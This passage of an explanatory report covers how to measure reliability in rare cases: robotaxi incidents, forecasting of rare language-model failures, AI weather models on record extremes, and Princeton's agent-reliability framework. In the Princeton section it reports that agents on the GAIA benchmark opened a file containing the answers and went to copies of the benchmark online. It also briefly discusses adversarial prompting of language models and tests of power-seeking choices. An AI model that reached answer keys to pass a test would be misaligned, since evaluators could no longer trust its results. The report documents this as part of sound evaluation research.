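The violations continued, and the Austin school district counted its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

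In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The incidents may not all have the cause described in the recall, since the January case involved a human mistake.

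### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road.

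The city's transport agency described the consequences to the state regulator in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo had disclosed that 829 of its cars were in the affected area and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In about 96% of these stoppages the car eventually drove on, which leaves up to 64 in which someone may have had to move it. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

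The agency warns that its records are incomplete because staff were dealing with the emergency, and that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from that done by the power cut. However, the stoppages were clearly not independent, because hundreds of cars ran the same software and relied on the same remote staff, so a single event affected many of them at once. Waymo says the confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller power cuts.

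### How a good average and these failures can both be true

When CBS News asked about the school-bus investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. That record counts crashes, so even if it is accurate, it leaves out failures such as driving past a school bus without hitting anyone or blocking an ambulance. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. That collision counts as an injury crash under Waymo's definition.

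Like the claims office's errors on novel claims, crashes in rare situations barely affect the average. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 0.011 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Suppose that one mile in every thousand involves an unusual situation in which Waymo's rate is ten times the human one, or 2.1 per million miles. Waymo's average would rise to about 0.013, still 94% below the human rate.

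The average matters a great deal to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because it covers most of the injuries the cars could prevent or cause. But it is little help in planning for an earthquake. The city needs evidence about that too, and more ordinary miles will supply very little of it.

### Simulation and staged scenarios

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulators, scenario tests and other methods. In a simulation, a developer can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

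Those results show that Waymo's software avoids many mistakes that now kill people. They are weaker evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because a set of crashes by human drivers contains none of them. A simulation also includes only what its designers put in. If they assume that remote staff answer within seconds, no backlog of requests will form in the simulation, however many traffic lights without power they add.

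Testers can stage a scenario with real equipment, for example by parking a school bus with its lights flashing on a closed track and checking whether the car waits. Running this test on every new release might have caught the August 2025 fault before the software reached public roads. The number of runs limits how low a failure rate the test can establish, and 300 successful runs give an upper bound of 1% for that scenario. Testers also need to know how often the scenario occurs in real traffic to convert the result into a failure rate per mile.

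The power cut shows that a staged test can be too small. One car tested at one dark signal would probably have passed, since Waymo's cars handled thousands of dark signals that day. Only a test with hundreds of cars, or at least hundreds of simultaneous requests to the remote staff, would have revealed the problem. San Francisco has asked the state to make operators write emergency plans and test them with local agencies on paper, and also on the road if an agency requests it. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should require proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

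### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as hard braking just before a collision. Near misses are more common than accidents, so an organisation can measure their rate sooner. For a count of k independent events, the 95% margin is very roughly 1.96 / √k of the count. That is about 10% for 400 near misses and more than 100% for three serious crashes.

Waymo found its school-bus fault through near misses. In October 2025 its engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often, and they traced the cause before anyone was hurt. But an organisation can use near misses to estimate how often people will be hurt only if it knows what share of them end in harm. The 12 cited passes, none of which led to a collision, are too few to estimate that share well. The exact form of the rule of three, which is better for such small numbers, gives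 an upper bound of about 22% on the chance of a collision per pass.

A company also cannot safely assume that the ratio for human drivers applies to its software. A person who drives past a school bus may not have seen it, whereas Waymo says its cars' sensors would still allow them to detect and avoid children. The same near miss may therefore be less dangerous when software is driving, or more dangerous if the software has some other weakness. Near-miss counts also depend on how a near miss is defined. A system that logs hard braking will not record a car that sits still in front of an ambulance.

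### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can also try to make a system fail. To test a language model, they might write hostile requests or use a program to alter a request repeatedly until the model misbehaves. This can uncover a failure that a random sample of the same size would miss, and the developer can then fix it.

But a search doesn't measure how often the failure will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search may find a failure so unlikely that no user would ever trigger it. It may also miss a common one because the program got stuck or the testers were altering the wrong part of the input. For example, a team that spends a month on hostile wording may never try an ordinary request with a very long attachment.

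### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in a test. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a request that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate that probability for each request and study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Their method has five steps:

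1. Choose a behaviour to look for, and draw a sample of requests from the same source as those the model will receive in use.
2. For each request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Testers can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's output probabilities.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
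4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of all requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics dealing with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S falls in an approximately straight line at high scores.

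Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). On a straight line, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds.

| Number of requests | Highest p to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
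| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The model could easily have given no harmful answer during the test, yet 100,000 requests would probably include one that elicits a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. The total risk can be high even if no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

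### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

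| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with p above a set level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

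These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a revealing keyword. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%. They also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power, but only with artificial multiple-choice questions.

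A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is still more useful than assuming that a test with no failures means no risk, but it is not precise enough to certify that a system meets a strict limit. The largest sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale, but they did not test this.

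The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, so the study did not cover distribution shift. The claims office could run its agent 100 times on each of 1,000 old claims and forecast the risk of a disastrous payment in a year of similar claims, but not in a year with a large fire.

### Failures that nobody imagined

Extrapolation also requires someone to choose in advance which behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues could forecast harmful instructions because they knew what to look for in the answers. If the claims office checks only for payments to the wrong account, it will get no warning that the agent has begun deleting attachments. Likewise, designers can simulate or stage only situations they have thought of, and testers who deliberately search for failures can find only those they would recognise.

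Records of real failures give some idea of how many kinds are still missing. A method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the kinds that have occurred exactly once:

share of future failures that will be of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all failures seen

Suppose the claims office has recorded 40 serious errors, and ten of them are each the only example of its kind. Then about a quarter of its next serious errors will be of kinds it has not yet seen. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that officers notice the errors. It does not cover what the new kinds are or how much harm they will do.

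Real use can reveal a failure that nobody thought of, but somebody may be hurt when it does. An organisation can reduce the harm by starting with few cases, limiting what the system may do, and keeping a quick way to restrict it further. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and kept those limits tighter while it worked on a permanent fix. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that the cars could enter closed construction zones at speed. The claims office could cap the payments an agent makes without an officer's approval, which would limit the loss from a mistaken payment, whatever caused it.

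## Judging AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasters, unlike most organisations, see enough rare cases to measure how a system handles them. They learn the outcome of every forecast within days, and thousands of local records are broken each year. A record is beyond anything in a system's training data for that place and month, which makes it a good test of whether machine-learning systems fail outside their training data. In 2026 researchers ran that test several times and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

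### How physics-based and AI forecasts differ

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves equations for how air moves, warms and cools. The same equations apply at 45°C as at 25°C, even if the place has never been that hot. Researchers usually compare AI models with a physics-based one, the high-resolution forecast (HRES) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

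Most AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, rather than solving such equations. They are usually trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. A trained AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, although most still rely on a physics-based system to estimate the forecast's starting conditions.

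HRES and many AI models also differ in what a single forecast represents. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, depending on when a front arrives. An AI model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast the mean, 35°C. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will forecast a high near 30°C or near 40°C.

Both are deterministic forecasts, which give one value for each place and time. A probabilistic system instead produces an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 slightly different forecasts. If ten of the 50 exceed 38°C, the forecast chance of exceeding 38°C is 20%.

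### The first global test on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the deterministic AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Earlier studies of single events had disagreed. In a talk, Zhang and colleagues gave the example of 2021, when AI models forecast a North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave.

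The researchers looked for every record in a year to avoid depending on a few events. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything more extreme in the test year counted as a record, so an unusually warm January day could be a heat record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not all separate events.

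Across all the weather of 2020, all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

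The AI models also tended to underestimate extremes. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records, and they predicted too few records overall. The underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

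In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. Some coverage, including *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), presented the result as a limit of AI models in general, but the study tested only deterministic models.

### Why scoring only the records rewards crying wolf

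The main comparison measured errors only when a record was broken. This creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts a record every day will do well on such a test, because it leaves out all the days on which the prediction was wrong.

Even an ideal forecaster looks biased in such a test. Take an outcome that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that an ideal forecast explains 80% of its variance. The other 20% is chance that nobody could predict. When the ideal forecast is 2, the outcomes average 2, so the forecaster has no bias. But the days on which the outcome exceeded 2 include many on which chance pushed it up. For those days,

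average shortfall = unexplained share of variance × average outcome

| Days included | Average outcome | Average ideal forecast | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome above 2 | 2.37 | 1.90 | 0.47 |
| Outcome above 3 | 3.28 | 2.63 | 0.66 |

The shortfall grows with the threshold, much as it did for the AI models, even though this forecaster has no flaws. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that any ideal forecast of the mean will fall short in this way, and that for a given forecast the expected shortfall cannot shrink as the threshold rises. Real data mix many places and dates, so they may not follow the pattern exactly.

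A useless forecaster can even beat the ideal one on days with extreme outcomes. Forecasting 2.37 every day gives a root-mean-square error of 0.34 on days when the outcome exceeds 2, compared with 0.62 for the ideal forecaster. Over all days, the error is 2.58 for the constant forecast and 0.45 for the ideal forecaster.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks. They compared how precisely and how often each system predicted that a record would fall, which takes false alarms into account, and HRES still did better. They also compared HRES with GraphCast at times when both forecast a record, whether or not one followed, and HRES had smaller errors. The dilemma therefore can't explain their whole result, but it does mean that a growing shortfall is not good evidence of a cap.

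### Threshold-weighted scores

A tester can concentrate on extremes without leaving out the false alarms. The tester fixes a threshold u in advance, such as the old record, and scores every day, but counts only the part of the forecast beyond u. For a probabilistic forecast of heat, the score is

score = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, with z running from u to infinity

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and x is the temperature that occurred. The term 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x is no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. For each temperature above the old record, the tester compares the forecast probability of staying at or below it with what happened, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, and a lower score is better.

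Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate this with an old record of 40°C and a bell-curve forecast centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The table compares this forecast's scores for two outcomes with those of a cooler forecast with the same spread.

| Forecast centred on | Score if it reaches 43°C | Score if it reaches 38°C |
|---|---|---|
| 41°C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 36°C | 3.00 | 0.00 |

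The cooler forecast scores worse than the hotter one only when the record falls. If 43°C and 38°C were the only possible outcomes, the hotter forecast would have the better average score only if the record fell more than about 28% of the time. Someone who forecast 41°C every day to avoid missing a record would score worse on all the ordinary days.

### Misses and false alarms

Three preprints from October 2026 re-examined the question. In one of them, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the operational versions of three deterministic AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) on forecasts from 2022.

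HRES again generally did best when Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on records that had occurred. With threshold-weighted squared error, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. The counts behind these scores explain the reversal.

| | Heat records missed | Heat record forecasts that were wrong | Wind records missed | Wind record forecasts that were wrong |
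|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, and Aurora forecast 62% fewer. False alarms made up between 65% and 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error, depending on the type of record. Misses were the largest part of the AI models' error in every case except GraphCast's heat forecasts, where false alarms contributed most.

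Threshold-weighted squared error can also treat errors of the same size unequally. If the old record is 40°C, a forecast of 39°C on a day that reaches 41°C adds 1 to the total, while a forecast of 41°C on a day that reaches 39°C adds 3. Both forecasts are wrong by 2°C, but a city deciding whether to open cooling centres might well consider the missed record worse. Scoring only days that broke records ignores false alarms, and threshold weighting can count them heavily, so neither method suits every user.

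Biegert and colleagues also separated discrimination (how much information a forecast contains about the outcome) from calibration. Forecasts are calibrated in this sense if, for example, days with a forecast of 41°C average 41°C. Discrimination was similar for all the models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest, and most of the difference in scores came from calibration. A user might therefore catch more records with an AI model by issuing a warning at a forecast of, say, 39°C instead of 40°C, but would also issue more false alarms.

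### AI ensembles beyond past records

The other two preprints tested probabilistic systems. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They first used records from 1979 to 2021 as the threshold, then made it more extreme in steps scaled to the year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extremes.

With the threshold set at the old record, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores for temperature than the physics-based ensemble. For forecasts made two days ahead, their scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. With the threshold two units beyond the record, they were 55% to 62% better for heat and 20% to 42% better for cold. The advantage narrowed at longer lead times.

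The large figure for deep heat records should be treated with caution. Only 28 cases in the data were that extreme, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI ensembles' advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, one AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2, did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The evidence for cold records is stronger. On the 203 deepest cold cases, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

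For winds at the old record, forecast two days ahead, three AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, U-Cast and ArchesWeatherGen) were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of a larger system, was 29% worse. For winds two units beyond the record, forecast ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen remained better throughout.

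Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, only on heat. They set their thresholds beforehand using the years 1979 to 2017. They judged forecasts of whether a record would be broken by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not). A 30% forecast therefore scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not.

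Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Weather services usually correct the physics-based ensemble statistically before they use it. A simple correction of this kind improved its score by 14%, so the AI ensembles still scored better.

Wessel and colleagues also counted the records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. These made up 39% to 45% of records for the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time, but only 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI systems on this measure, at 9% to 16%, but partly because it overestimated the probability of records, an error that can't be detected by counting misses alone.

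### Choosing what counts as the true weather

All these scores compare forecasts with a record of past weather. Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers use gridded estimates such as ERA5 as the record. Another estimate, HRES-fc0, consists of the starting state of each HRES forecast. It comes from a newer version of ECMWF's model than ERA5 does, with finer resolution.

The reference datasets ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often differ on which cases broke records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. AI models also inherit the biases of their training data, so the choice of reference can determine which system scores best.

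Van Velthoven and colleagues showed this with deterministic forecasts from 2020. They kept the forecasts and the selected records the same and changed only the reference used to calculate the errors. The table gives typical errors for forecasts two days ahead.

| Records in ERA5 | HRES, measured against ERA5 | GraphCast, measured against ERA5 | HRES, measured against HRES-fc0 | GraphCast, measured against HRES-fc0 |
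|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (metres per second) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

GraphCast forecasts heat and cold better than HRES when both are measured against ERA5, but worse when both are measured against HRES-fc0. HRES forecasts wind better under either reference. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of measuring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. In this table, that would give errors on heat of 0.87°C for HRES and 1.42°C for GraphCast. Zhang and colleagues also tested all systems against HRES-fc0, which favours HRES here.

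The reversal for heat persists even in cases where both systems had forecast a record. Selecting cases this way avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but the result still depends on the reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid than Zhang and colleagues, so they did not repeat the original test exactly.

The AI ensembles' measured success on record heat also depends partly on the dataset used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES-fc0, which developers had also used to fine-tune both AI systems. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles had better Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for records three and a half days ahead, but worse scores at three days.

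Wessel and colleagues used readings from 5,778 weather stations and compared each station with its own past. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half. WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

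The comparison with station readings is the best evidence in the dispute that AI ensembles are better at forecasting record heat, because neither system was trained directly on those readings. The check is not completely independent, since ECMWF uses the same readings to produce both gridded estimates. At three days, the advantage was also less than half as large as when the forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0.

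### What the dispute settles and leaves open

Deterministic AI models forecast too few records. In Biegert and colleagues' test, alerts issued only when GraphCast forecast a new record would have missed 70% of the heat records, compared with 47% for HRES. But even a perfect forecast of the mean would stay below many records, so these misses don't show that the models can't extrapolate.

The results for AI ensembles contradict the broader claim that AI forecasts fail whenever the temperature passes a local record. They do not show that AI ensembles are better for every extreme, because the wind results are mixed and none of these studies tested rainfall records. The main results of both ensemble studies come from a single year, 2022, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

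It is also unclear how novel these records were to the AI models. The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but global training data include many hotter days elsewhere. A local record therefore tests whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new place or season, but not necessarily whether it can predict weather unlike anything in its training data. Wessel and colleagues point to a more direct experiment, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and test whether it can still forecast them.

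### Fixing the hard cases in advance

The same mistake is easy to make when testing other systems. Suppose the invented claims office receives 400 claims without receipts after a fire, and 100 of them are valid. Worried about refusing fire victims, the office tests its system only on those 100. A system that pays every claim would score 100% on this test but be right on only 25% of all 400 claims.

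The office should define hard cases using facts it knows before it decides a claim, such as missing receipts and an address in the affected district. It should then score every claim in that class, whatever the outcome, and report wrong refusals and wrong payments separately. It should decide in advance how to weigh the two errors and who will supply the right answers, as with the rule for withdrawing a system.

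## Measuring reliability beyond average accuracy

Testing an agent once on each hard case shows only how it did on that attempt. A language-model agent can handle the same case differently the next day, so two agents with the same accuracy may fail in very different ways. Suppose the invented claims office compares two agents that each succeed 90% of the time. The steady agent always fails the same tenth of tasks, while the erratic one has a one in ten chance of failing any task on each attempt.

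| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks passed five times out of five | 90% | 59% (0.9⁵) |
| Tasks passed at least once in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |
| Correct by majority vote of five attempts | 90% | 99.1% |

(The last row assumes that each task is a yes-or-no decision.)

The steady agent is preferable if the office can find out which tasks it fails. If those tasks all involve handwritten letters, for example, officers can take those claims and leave the rest to the agent. But if nobody notices the pattern, the agent will wrongly refuse the same kind of claimant every time, even on a second attempt.

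Both agents make the same number of errors, but the erratic one is preferable if the office can easily check answers or run the agent several times before acting. This is possible for decisions that can be tested before they take effect, but not for payments that the agent sends during a run. If the agent makes only one attempt per claim, two people with identical claims may get different decisions, which an office would find hard to defend.

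### The Princeton framework

Rabanser and colleagues presented a way to measure such differences at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided reliability into four parts.

| Part | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Success or failure, the type and order of actions, and the cost of repeated runs |
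| Robustness | Does it withstand changed conditions? | Accuracy with tool failures, reformatted data or reworded instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | The share of tasks without a violation, and the severity of violations |

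The robustness tests change the form of a task but keep its meaning. For example, an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9 (72/80). A high score is therefore evidence that an agent stays nearly as accurate when familiar tasks take an unfamiliar form, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle new kinds of tasks.

### Consistency over repeated runs

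To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and note the share of runs that succeed, p. Then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three runs out of five, the score for that task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

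The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64, or (1.8 − 1)². With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, because a few runs often agree by chance.

Consistency needs to be read together with accuracy, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another agent with 66.5% accuracy has a consistency of only 0.69.

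These figures can't be compared with those in the first version of the study, because the original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four successes in five therefore scored the same as three. Princeton corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake, and four successes in five now score 0.36.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks is no substitute for testing it on more tasks. If the claims office runs an agent five times on each of its 92 novel claims, it has 460 results but still only 92 claims. For the steady agent, the four extra runs per claim add nothing to what the office knows about other novel claims, so the margin of error on the agent's accuracy stays at about ten percentage points.

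### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. To measure it, testers sort N answers into groups with similar confidence. If group b contains n_b answers,

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

The Brier score, familiar from the weather studies, instead compares each answer with its own outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure):

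Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both measures, but they can rank agents differently on how useful their confidence is. The steady agent is right 90% of the time, so if it reports 90% confidence after every task, its calibration error is zero. Suppose instead that it reports 98% after the tasks it gets right and 20% after those it gets wrong.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
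|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0 | 0.09 |
| 98% on successes, 20% on failures | 0.038 | 0.004 |

The calibration error is slightly worse in the second row, but there an officer could tell exactly which answers to check. The difference between the rows is discrimination, or how well confidence ranks successes above failures, which Rabanser and colleagues measure with the AUC. An office that wants to refer doubtful cases to people needs discrimination more than perfect calibration.

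The Brier score reflects both properties, so the researchers use it alone for their overall predictability score, subtracting it from 1 so that higher is better. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that always states its true success rate has a Brier score of 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.25 if it is right half the time. Part of an improvement in predictability may therefore come from agents getting more tasks right.

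### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and behaves well in the rest has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores are all 0.80, averaging the four would give 0.8475, only a quarter of a percentage point below the 0.85 for an agent that never breaks a rule. The researchers therefore treat safety as a constraint that an agent has to meet, however well it scores on the other three.

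The separate score combines how often violations occur with how severe they are, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). An office should therefore ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

### How the researchers tested 15 models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. It also attempted the 26 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench that have no known grading errors. The researchers did the following:

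- They ran every task five times, with the setting that controls random variation at zero where the model allowed it.
- They had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- They interrupted 20% of the agent's calls to its tools with faults such as timeouts and server errors.
- They renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM.
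- They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
- They had GPT-4o read the record of each run, look for broken rules and grade the severity of errors.

Princeton researchers found that agents tested on GAIA could open a file containing the right answers, and that many had gone straight to copies of the benchmark online. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the final results, which would otherwise have meant little.

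### Small gains in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, although the newest models are noticeably more accurate.

Consistency improved least. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

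The agents were highly robust to tool failures and changed formats, but less so to reworded instructions. Several models lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when a request gave the same information in a more casual style. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents cope with broken tools better than with casual wording, but their fault test may have been too easy. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries an interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. With 20% of calls interrupted, only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent had to deal with.

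The results for predictability were mixed. Calibration clearly improved in recent models, and Anthropic's models were the best calibrated, but nearly all the models remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So an agent can get better at estimating its overall success rate without getting better at identifying which tasks it failed.

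Newer models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare.

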